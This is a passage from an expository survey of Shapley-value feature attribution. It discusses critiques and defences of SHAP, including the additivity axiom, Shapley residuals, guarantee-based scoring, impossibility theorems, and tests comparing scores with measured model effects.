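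Additivity affects the scores in other games. To show this, Kumar and colleagues drop the axiom and consider a rule that gives nothing to features that never add anything and divides the total equally among the rest. This rule satisfies all the other axioms. In the loan example from the start, where income got 25 points and debt 10, it would give each 17.5. In a linear model, it would give the same score to every feature that affects the prediction, regardless of its coefficient. Shapley values follow the coefficients because they also satisfy additivity. Kumar and colleagues believe that Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as the equal-shares rule is about linear ones.

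Game theorists have also doubted the axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote the 1994 textbook *A Course in Game Theory*, in which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". One difficulty is that the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. It does for some models, such as a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It is natural to want the forest's explanation to be the average of its trees' explanations.

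The version of the uniqueness theorem that Lundberg and Lee used for SHAP reaches the same values with consistency in place of additivity. Consistency means that a feature's score cannot fall if the feature contributes at least as much as before. The equal-shares rule violates this requirement. If debt added ten points less in both orders, income would still add 20 or 30 points, but its equal share would drop from 17.5 to 12.5. Consistency is easier to defend than additivity as a requirement on explanations, so doubts about additivity do not undermine the theorem. Replacing additivity with consistency does not change the result in the product example, however, because any rule that satisfies symmetry and completeness gives the same answer there.

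### What an average over orders hides

The loss is more serious when a feature raises the expected output in one order and lowers it in another. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that decides admissions from an applicant's sex and department alone. It computes g + d − 2gd and admits the applicant if the result is positive. Here g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other.

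A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, whereas a man who applies there gets 2, so her sex decided the case. But if the two features are independent and average zero, the Shapley values for her sex and department are both 0. Learning her sex first raises the expected result by 1, and learning it after her department lowers the result by 1, so these changes cancel. An auditor who looked only at the Shapley values would miss the discrimination.

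Shapley residuals measure how much of a feature's behaviour such averages leave out. The calculation treats the game as a cube with one corner for each group of features. An edge joins two groups that differ by a single feature. To compute the residual of feature i:

1. Write i's marginal contributions on the edges where it joins a group, and write zero on all the other edges.
2. Set the corner for the empty group to zero, and look for values at the other corners whose differences come as close as possible to the numbers on the edges, by least squares.
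3. Read off the value at the corner where all the features are present, which is i's Shapley value.
4. Collect the mismatches that remain on the edges, which together form the residual.

The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every group. With only two features, the residual's length is half the size of their interaction. In the loan example, income and debt together are worth 10 points more than the sum of what each is worth alone, so each has a residual of length 5. In the admissions example, the residuals have length 1 although the scores are 0.

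Residuals can also distinguish models with identical scores. Consider x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), both models predict 3 and every feature has a score of 1. Raising x₂ to 2 increases the prediction to 4 in the first model and 5 in the second. All the residuals are zero in the first model, but x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals in the second. The residual of x₂ and x₃ as a pair is zero, which means they interact only with each other.

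The same effect appeared in a decision tree that Kumar and colleagues trained to predict whether an office was occupied, using the light level and the hour. For one reading (light level 320 at hour 10), the tree gave a 0.01 probability of occupancy, compared with an average of 0.24. Learning the light level before the hour raised the expected probability by 0.16, but learning it after the hour lowered it by 0.24. These changes average −0.04, so light looks unimportant even though it changed the prediction substantially in both orders.

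With the conditional value function, a residual can come from correlation in the data as well as from interactions in the model. For the model x₁ + 3x₂, the input (1, 1) and a correlation of α between the features, the conditional scores are 1 + α and 3 − α. As α approaches 1, both scores approach 2, although the coefficients are still 1 and 3. Both residuals have length 2α, a sign that the scores should not be treated as effects of changing one input.

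The method can handle only about 20 to 30 features because it evaluates every group of them. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that practitioners may misread residuals just as they misread Shapley values.

### How Shapley values share out interactions

Residuals show how much information is missing. Interaction indices are meant to supply it by scoring pairs or larger groups of features. The loan example would then have separate scores of 20 for income, 5 for debt and 10 for the two together. Several such indices exist, and they divide higher-order interactions in different ways.

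Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, use this idea to explain what an ordinary Shapley value contains. A generalized additive model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, so it can bend in each feature but has no interactions. One can extend it with terms for pairs, triples and larger groups until it can represent any function. There are many ways to break a function into such terms, and each value function selects one of them. For two features i and j, the pair term is

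fᵢⱼ = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j})

where v is measured from the baseline. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the Shapley value of feature i is then

φ(i) = fᵢ + ½ (sum of i's pair terms) + ⅓ (sum of i's triple terms) + … + (1/d) (the term for all d features)

The formula thus divides each interaction equally among the features that take part in it. The product model has only one term, which involves all d features, so each gets f(x)/d. A feature can also take part in several strong interactions and still score zero, if the interactions have different signs and cancel out. A reader cannot tell from a single Shapley value whether it came from a feature acting alone or from a mixture of interactions.

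By the same formula, if the model has no interactions, the interventional scores recover every feature's curve exactly, even when the features are correlated. The conditional scores do so if the features are also independent. These results apply to nonlinear models too, because the curves may take any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this by training a generalized additive model on census data about commuting and running the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. The scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

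How far this helps in practice depends on how many interactions real models contain. Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models with boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four data sets. The additive models were fairly accurate, though on the more complex data sets at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better. A random forest that predicted income relied on interactions among many features at once. Even scores for all pairs of features leave much of such a model unexplained.

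Adding higher-order terms soon makes an explanation unwieldy, since twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. High-order terms are also hard to estimate. In tests on a checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-way interaction reliably, but measuring it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples.

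They do not claim that Shapley values suit every function. One of their examples suggests that a function can sometimes be simple in a way that the additive form does not capture. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction, but one can explain its prediction by describing the procedure and showing the few stored cases that determined it.

### Totals that need dividing

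The defence of Shapley values is strongest where somebody really does want to divide a total. Explained variance, the original use of the method in statistics, is a good example. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, set out why it fits the game better than a single prediction does. The worth of a set of features is the share of the outcome's variance that they can predict:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | Xₛ]) / Var(Y)

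This number is never negative and never falls when a feature is added, so no contribution can cancel another, and people can read the scores as percentages of the variance. A higher worth also means better prediction.

The expected output used to explain one prediction has none of these properties. It may rise or fall as features become known, and a higher value does not mean that the known features are more informative. It also depends on parts of the model that were not used for that prediction. Suppose a bank scores renters with a linear formula based on income and debt, and homeowners with another based on savings and age. All the features are independent, and half of the applicants rent. A renter's savings still get a score, because savings become known before housing status in half of the orders. That score is a quarter of what it would be if the homeowners' formula applied to everyone.

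This is consistent with the rule that the interventional function gives nothing to an unused feature, because that rule covers features that never affect the model, and savings do affect it for homeowners. Amoukou and Brunel still consider such credit a fault in a local explanation. They instead group cases in which the features have similar importance, then measure how much worse predictions in each group become without a given feature.

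*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) treats Shapley values as an additive fit to a game. They are the numbers whose sums come closest to the worth of each group of features, with the most weight on very small and very large groups. Irrelevant or correlated features can make this fit poor, even when the worth of a group is the R² of a regression. A feature's share of the total is then still fair by the axioms, but the amount the feature adds to R² depends on which other features are in the regression.

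She's method fits an increasing function T along with the scores, so that T(v(S)) is close to the sum of the transformed scores of the features in S. It can describe, for example, games in which a group is worth only as much as its best member. If one member is worth 10 alone and the other 4, the pair is worth 10, and the Shapley values are 8 and 2. The method can recover scores close to 10 and 4, but those add up to 14, so they no longer divide the total between the members, which is the property that made Shapley values attractive here.

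### The deciding feature can score zero

Methods that explain a single prediction usually define the worth of a group of features as the model's expected output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the problems come from this choice and that Shapley values themselves are sound.

Their case rests on examples such as a small tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. All four inputs are equally likely, and the prediction to explain is the output of 1 for the input (1, 1). The value x₁ = 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is.

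| Known features | Expected output | Do they guarantee the output? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | No |
| Feature 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Feature 2 | 5/4 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

When feature 1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4. When it comes second, it lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, a contribution of −1/4. Its Shapley value is therefore 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Feature 2 gets all of the credit even though feature 1 alone determines the prediction.

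*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) generalizes the example by replacing the outputs 3/2 and −1/2 with 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α, where α can be any nonzero number. Feature 1 still scores 0, while feature 2 scores α, which can be as large as one likes. Neither replacement affects the tree's output when x₁ = 1.

These outputs were chosen so that the contributions cancel exactly. A slightly different tree would give feature 1 a small score instead of zero, but the ranking would still be reversed. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) also describe examples with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem is not limited to step-like models.

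The criticism began with true-or-false classifiers. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) set out to check how closely the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values. They found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. The exact values also disagreed with a logical analysis of the same classifiers, a mismatch that better approximation could not fix.

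One of their classifiers outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0, and x₃ does not affect that result. With all inputs equally likely, the exact scores of the three features are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. x₃ gets its 1/8 from orders in which it is revealed before x₁, just as the renter's savings got their score.

### A game about guarantees

The logical analysis starts from sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. Numerical predictions may count as the same if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the two-feature tree, the only minimal sufficient set contains feature 1 alone, so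 feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not.

Létoffé and colleagues turn this into a game with a simple value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

They then apply the usual Shapley formula. In the tree, feature 1 completes the guarantee in both orders, so it scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. The axioms still hold. The same theorem therefore justifies scores of 0 and 1/4 for one game and 1 and 0 for the other, and provides no reason to prefer either.

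The new game resembles a vote in which a coalition either wins or loses. Shapley and Martin Shubik used such games in 1954 to measure the power of committee members by how often each one turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A feature's score is the share of orders in which adding it makes the prediction certain. Contributions are always 0 or 1, so they cannot cancel. Irrelevant features therefore always score 0, and relevant ones score above 0. The game also works when the predictions are categories such as "cat" and "dog", which cannot be averaged.

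Létoffé and colleagues justify this game with further requirements, such as the rule that a feature must score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. This is a legitimate way to choose a game, but the rule assumes that importance means logical relevance. Someone who wants to know how features moved a prediction away from its average has no reason to accept that rule.

### How much the two rankings differ

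The software nuSHAP computes the guarantee-based scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared it with SHAP on eleven data sets, using 50 predictions from each, or 20 for the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones, so that differences in the results could not come from sampling.

The comparison used rank-biased overlap, which measures how many features two rankings share among their top one, top two and so on, up to the top five. Each step has half the weight of the one before, so the highest places count most. A score of 0 means that the two top fives share no features. The last column below gives the overlap expected between two random rankings, calculated from this definition.

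| Data set | Features | Model | Mean overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect-4 | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.04 |
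| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between SHAP and nuSHAP. Their figures support this for MNIST and perhaps for coil2000, but not for the other data sets. The overlap is high on iris and mux6, and greater than chance on all ten tabular data sets. Because nuSHAP scores are never negative, it makes sense to rank the SHAP scores by absolute size. Doing so changes most of the means only slightly but raises the one for dna to 0.43.

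Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, who first published these figures in 2025, were surprised that the overlap never reached 1. This is probably because of how the measure is calculated. If the sum stops at the fifth place, the weights add up to only 0.97, and with the four features of iris they add up to 0.94. The highest values in the results are 0.97 for mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the two tools probably agreed completely about the top features on some predictions.

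The low overlap on the larger data sets still matters because a user would see quite different features at the top of the two lists, but it does not show that SHAP's list is the wrong one. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it conflicts with logical relevance, so any such conflict counts against SHAP by definition.

### Two questions about one prediction

A defender of the usual scores can reply that the zero in the tree is correct, because feature 1 raised the expected output by 1/4 in one order and lowered it by 1/4 in the other, which averages to zero. The scores measure what moved the output away from its average, whereas sufficient sets identify what guarantees the output, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

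This reply is sound, but it justifies the scores better than it justifies the way people use them. Someone who reads a score of 0 as "this feature doesn't matter" will be wrong about the tree, where changing x₁ is the only way to change the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko themselves took a zero to mean that a feature makes no contribution. Feature 1 has a residual of length 1/4, which would at least warn the reader.

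Other defenders point to the method's record. In 2025 work quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik acknowledge that studies have found limitations but say that SHAP has proved effective and contributed to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want the main conclusions of publications that relied on SHAP to be reassessed. A good record could show that the scores are useful for particular tasks, but it would need evidence from those tasks, which citation counts do not provide.

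The guarantee-based game also has serious limits, starting with its all-or-nothing standard. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a high income unless any of ten other fields contains an error code, and each field has 1,000 equally likely values, one of which is the error code. For an approved applicant, a high income alone makes approval 99% certain. But only income and all ten fields together guarantee it, so each of the eleven features scores 1/11. The usual game gives income nearly all of the credit, which most people would find more helpful. One could relax the standard to, say, 99% certainty, but then someone would have to choose the threshold.

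The new game also does badly on linear models, where the usual scores do best. If two outputs count as the same only when they are equal, any unknown feature with a non-zero coefficient could change the output. Only the full set of these features is therefore sufficient, and they all get equal scores regardless of their coefficients. This is the equal-shares rule that made additivity look necessary. Treating close outputs as the same helps only if the features have limited ranges. The product of 10, 1 and 0.1 still gets three equal scores.

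Another limit is the time it takes to check a guarantee. Fast methods exist for some families of models, but for complex models the exact check takes too long to repeat over thousands of groups of features. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that there is probably no fast algorithm for computing scores that respect relevance, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

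nuSHAP avoids the exact check by looking only at a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if no sampled input with matching values gets a different prediction. This makes the tool fast: it took an average of 49 seconds per MNIST image, while SHAP took 281. But a set may pass only because the sample happens to contain no counterexample. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé describe such explanations as accurate about the data but not about the model, so the practical version gives up the guarantee that was the main argument for the new game.

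## What can be inferred about a model from its scores

People usually use Shapley values to answer other questions, such as what would happen to a patient's predicted risk if her blood pressure rose, or whether they could drop a column from the data without harm. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a medical paper that uses interventional Shapley values, gives the usual interpretation that a positive attribution means the feature "generally increases the output of the model" and a negative one means the feature generally decreases it. Even for very simple models, two natural inferences from this interpretation can be wrong: that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the prediction, and that a feature with a score of zero doesn't matter.

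### What the sign of a score leaves open

In the linear model from earlier, every extra thousand dollars of income adds 2 points to a loan score. An applicant who earns ten thousand less than the average gets a Shapley value of −20 for income, yet earning more would raise her score. An applicant with exactly average income gets 0, although a change in income would affect her score as much as anyone else's. The Shapley value compares each applicant's income with the average, whereas the user wants to know how the score would change if the applicant's income changed.

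For a linear model, dividing the score by the applicant's distance from the average gives the coefficient, here −20/−10 = 2 points per thousand dollars. But the reader has to know that the model is linear and what the average is, and the division is impossible for an applicant whose value equals the average.

The problem is worse when a feature's effect follows a curve. Suppose a bank's model adds 10 points for each of an applicant's first four credit cards and subtracts 5 for each card after that, and the average applicant gets 20 points from cards. An applicant with five cards gets 35 points from them, so her Shapley score for cards is +15, but a sixth card would lower her total by 5. An applicant with two cards has a score of 0, but a third card would raise her total by 10. This can happen even when the model is perfectly additive, a case in which Bordt and von Luxburg showed that Shapley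 values recover the model's curves exactly. A user who wants to know the effect of another card needs the slope of the curve, but the score gives only its height at the applicant's current number of cards.

### A score of zero on every data point

A feature may score zero for one person only because of that person's particular feature values, so analysts often average the absolute scores over a whole data set and discard the features whose averages are small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this is unsound, even when the average is exactly zero. They used linear programming to build a function on ring-shaped data. The function clearly depends on a certain feature, but that feature's interventional score is 0 everywhere on the ring.

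A smaller example shows how this can happen. Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 4x₂²) and a data set with four equally common inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this data the output always equals x₁, but feature 1 scores zero in every row. For the input (1, 0), adding x₁ after x₂ raises the expected output from 0 to 1. When x₁ is added first, the interventional function fills in x₂ from the whole population. Half the time, this produces an input such as (1, 1), which never occurs in the data and for which the model outputs −3. The expected output then falls from 0 to −1, so the two contributions cancel.

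Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix this by also examining the scores on those artificial inputs. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, computes the scores on the shuffled rows, and averages each feature's absolute scores. In the example, feature 1 scores −2 at the input (1, 1), which raises its average absolute score from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average on the shuffled data is small, dropping the feature has little effect on the predictions. This guarantee holds for the output of the Kernel SHAP algorithm even when that output approximates the exact Shapley values poorly.

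The converse is not guaranteed. A large average on shuffled data may come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur, so it doesn't show that the feature affects any real prediction.

### Inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models and a large family of methods, no rule for interpreting scores would let even a careful reader avoid the mistakes in these examples.

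An inference can be treated as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near one input, for example that a small rise in income would increase the output and that it would not. She uses the scores to choose between them. Her rule for choosing can be as complicated as she likes, and it can use the scores of all the features and involve chance.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability that she says "it would" when that is true, and specificity is the probability that she says "it would not" when that is true. Many different models could make a given answer true, and each probability is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

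Somebody who never looks at the scores and says "it would" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any other rate of guessing also gives two numbers that add up to 1, so a rule has to exceed 1 for the scores to be of any use. The theorem is that, for every rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" has the same meaning as before: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. "Linear" here isn't the additivity axiom, which concerns the sum of any two games. It concerns only models that are sums of separate curves, one for each feature, and requires each feature's score to be the one it would get if its curve were the whole model. Together the two properties fix the scores of such a model:

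φ(i) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

Interventional Shapley values are complete and linear. Conditional Shapley values can satisfy additivity but not be linear in this sense when features are correlated, because they can give credit to a feature whose curve is flat. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, is also complete and linear. It adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a single reference input, which is its baseline, to the actual input.

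The theorem assumes that the set of possible models includes some that behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline gives some weight to inputs outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

### Why opposite models can share a score

The proof works because the user asks about the model's behaviour near one input, but the score also depends on the model's average output over the baseline. Most of the baseline may lie far from that input.

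A hypothetical model uses only income and gives 60 points to an applicant who earns $50,000. Half of all applicants earn within $5,000 of her, spread evenly on both sides. Throughout this range, the score rises by 2 points per $1,000 in one version of the model and falls at the same rate in the other. Both versions give applicants in this range an average score of 60.

Any score is compatible with either slope, because the model's outputs for people outside the range can be chosen to produce that score. If those outputs average 40, the overall average is 50 in both versions, and the applicant gets +10 for income in both. If they average 60, she gets 0 in both, and if they average 80, she gets −10.

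The user sees the same score in both cases, so whatever rule she follows, she says "it would" with the same probability, p. Her sensitivity can't be higher than p, because the rising version is one of the models on which she has to be right. Her specificity can't be higher than 1 − p, because she also has to be right on the falling version. So her sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1.

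With many features, the same construction works on one curve at a time, since each feature's score depends only on its own curve. Seeing the full list of scores therefore doesn't help, and computing them more accurately doesn't either, because the proof already assumes the scores are exact. The argument also applies to questions other than slope, such as whether the model responds to a feature at all near this input, because a flat version and a steep version of the model have identical scores.

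The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete and depend only on how the model behaves immediately around the input. Altering the model elsewhere can't change them. Gradients are still limited, since they describe only the effect of an infinitesimal change.

### Models that nobody built to mislead

The natural objection is that a worst case proves little about ordinary models. Nobody adjusts a model's outputs for distant applicants to hide how it behaves near the applicant being explained, and a rule that fails on models adjusted this way might work well on ordinary ones.

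Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated this and also studied an average case, using simple functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x. For these functions, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response between a quarter and half of the time. Such numbers could arise if, for example, the reference input is 0 and we explain the prediction at x = 1. The score is then f(1) − f(0) = a − 1, while the slope at x = 1 is na − 1. They have opposite signs whenever a lies between 1/n and 1. With n = 2 and a = 0.75, the score is −0.25 but the slope is +0.5. If a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, their signs differ with probability (1 − 1/n)/2, which is a quarter for n = 2 and approaches a half as n grows.

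These are ordinary functions that dip and then rise, and a point on the rising part can still be lower than where the curve started.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on recourse and spurious features, using neural networks trained on tabular and image data. Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing something within their power. Spurious features are those the model should ignore but may depend on, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Using ten retrained networks and 20 examples, they compared SHAP and integrated gradients with three methods that the theorem doesn't cover: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They concluded that once a task is defined this concretely, repeatedly evaluating the model at changed inputs can outperform many of the more complex methods.

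That partly answers the objection, because ordinary training produced these networks. Experiments on a limited set of networks can show that the problem extends beyond specially built models, but they can't establish how often it arises for boosted trees and the other tabular models on which people run SHAP. The theorem doesn't settle how often it arises either, because a bound on the worst case is compatible with a rule that works most of the time.

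### Whether an explanation narrows down the model

Bilodeau and colleagues consider one specific question at a time. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether an explanation narrows the range of models the user might be dealing with.

Their definition has three steps. The user starts with a set F of possible models, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. She then learns the prediction for one input x₀, which leaves only the models that make the same prediction there. Finally she receives the explanation, which leaves only those that would also have received the same explanation:

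F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict whose explanation at x₀ matches f's

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. This excludes an explanation that merely repeats the prediction, which is perfectly faithful to the model but useless. The requirement is still very weak. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero at x₀ rules out only the trees that have a split exactly there. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it makes the set of remaining models less complex.

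They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit noise. Draw n inputs at random, give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The average quality of this match is the Rademacher complexity of the set:

Rₙ(F) = E[ largest value over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict). For linear models, the gradient is informative because the prediction and the gradient together determine the model, so F_explain contains only one function.

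Unlike a gradient, each SHAP score depends on the model's behaviour over large parts of the input space. Still, d scores give only d equations, which are too few to determine the model's average output for every group of known features. With twenty features, there are twenty equations and more than a million unknown averages.

Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP scores are never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores at x₀ depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. A tree with enough splits can fit any set of random labels inside tiny regions that avoid those points, and use the rest of the space to produce the required scores. The trees consistent with the explanation can therefore fit noise exactly as well as the full set of trees can.

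The same holds for additive models whose curves are unlimited trees. This is more surprising, because additive models are usually the example that shows Shapley values at their best. As in the credit-card example, the scores give one height on each curve, and a curve that can jump anywhere can take any value at the next point.

SHAP passes for trees of limited depth, because its scores can rule out some sets of labels. A tree with at most K levels has at most 2^K leaves, so fitting enough labels uses every leaf, and the tree's average output can then vary little. By completeness, that average equals the prediction minus the sum of the scores. If fitting a set of labels would force a different average, no tree that fits them can have produced the explanation.

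This argument uses only the sum of the SHAP scores, not how they divide that sum between the features. The same proof would work if a developer disclosed only the model's average output. So the result shows that scores for shallow trees carry some information, but it does not show that a reader can trust the ranking of the features.

### What a developer would have to add

Günther and colleagues describe several kinds of extra information that would make explanations informative:

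- The developer can state that the model belongs to a simple class, such as trees of limited depth. For gradient explanations, a sufficient statement is that the model's slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly.
- The developer can state that the explanation is stable. This takes two extra numbers, a radius r and a rate δ, and a promise that within distance r of the input the explanations of any two points differ by at most δ times the distance between them. Günther and colleagues prove that this works for gradients if the model's slopes are bounded, but they don't prove it for SHAP.
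- The explanation can cover a whole region. A rule such as "everyone with an income above 60 and a debt below 10 gets approved" is informative even about trees of unlimited depth, provided that it holds without exception and that some people fall under it. If it holds for only 95% of the region, it stops being informative about such trees.

A rule without exceptions is similar to the sufficient sets described in the previous section and just as hard to check. Each of these statements is also a claim about the model that the person receiving the explanation must either trust or have someone verify.

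*Local Additive Feature Attribution* ends with a ten-item checklist of what studies that use attributions should disclose. The reason given is that scores have meaning only relative to the mathematical assumptions behind them. A reader needs to know those assumptions to understand what a score measures. The reader also needs a fact about the model itself to infer how it behaves at any input other than the one explained.

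Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Based on their results, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods of this kind would be appropriate under that article unless the developer adds such information.

Günther and colleagues give two replies to the possible objection that a rejected applicant only wants to understand her own case, not to reconstruct the bank's model. First, the usual methods compute an explanation by probing the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily reflects the model's behaviour there. Second, a method is hard to judge if every explanation is treated in isolation, because a reason that holds at one point and implies nothing about any other is difficult to tell apart from an invented one. They also concede that their definition doesn't measure how much an explanation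 reveals or whether a person could use it.

A more serious doubt is that the theorem, by covering all trees of any depth, assumes a user who knows nothing about how models normally behave. Real users can reasonably expect that a model will usually give similar outputs for two applicants with nearly the same income, so they may be able to infer more from a Shapley score than the theorem implies.

### How much the scores reveal about trained models

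In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reasoned that an accurate account of what each feature does in a model should be enough to reconstruct the model's outputs. For each feature, they plotted SHAP scores from the training data against the feature's values, averaged the scores within 20 bins, and joined the averages into a curve. To reconstruct the model's output for a new input, they read each curve at the input's value for that feature and added the readings to a constant.

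Selbæk and Hammer did this for random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real data sets. On unseen data, the rebuilt predictions had an average R² of 0.80 against the model's own outputs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. With curves from LIME, the R² was 0.54. When they shuffled each SHAP curve, so that its effects were matched to the wrong feature values, the R² fell to −0.42.

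This is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that SHAP scores reveal nothing about complex models. Günther and colleagues maintain that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them together is too. That is true if the model could be any tree. Selbæk and Hammer's curves work because trained models are far more regular than arbitrary trees, so the average score in a bin is informative about the next person who falls into it.

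But most of the reconstruction is possible without Shapley values. In a control experiment, Selbæk and Hammer put the models' own predictions through the same binning and then fitted one coefficient per curve. These curves, which record how the average prediction varies with each feature, gave an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for SHAP curves treated in the same way.

SHAP's advantage over older methods also depends on the data. Partial dependence curves, one of those older methods, show the model's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value. SHAP beat them by about 0.10 on the real data sets before any coefficients were fitted, but did very slightly worse on five artificial data sets with independent features.

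Selbæk and Hammer warn that predicting the output for a new input by averaging the score totals of its neighbours would reveal nothing about SHAP. Completeness fixes every total, so fabricated scores with the right sums would give the same predictions.

Their evidence also concerns many scores taken together. An analyst with scores for people who hold one, two, three and more credit cards can see the curve rise and fall, but the applicant with five cards sees only her +15. Because the curves are averages, they can't show that an extra card helps some people with five cards and harms others. Selbæk and Hammer's additive predictors leave out all such interactions by design.

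### Scores compared with measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested more directly whether a feature's SHAP score reflects its effect, by changing the features. They worked with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. They trained two small classifiers on these features to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and computed SHAP scores for the classifiers. Then they increased each feature inside the language model and recorded whether this made the word "wonderful" more likely relative to "awful".

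The table shows the rank correlation between the average scores and the measured effects for 116 features. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

| Classifier | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The classifier's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The SHAP scores were a weak guide to how much a feature mattered, and neither of their correlations with the direction of its effect differed reliably from zero. The linear classifier's weights indicated direction much better, although its SHAP scores come from the same weights. This is probably because SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, which also made the low-income applicant's score negative. That distance is positive for some sentences and negative for others, so averaging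 the scores over many sentences largely removes the sign of the weight.

Scores for individual sentences matched the direction of the effects better than averaged scores did. In a test that switched features off one sentence at a time, counting only active features, the linear classifier's scores for each sentence had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. A correlation of 0.14 is still too weak to rely on for predicting what a change would do.

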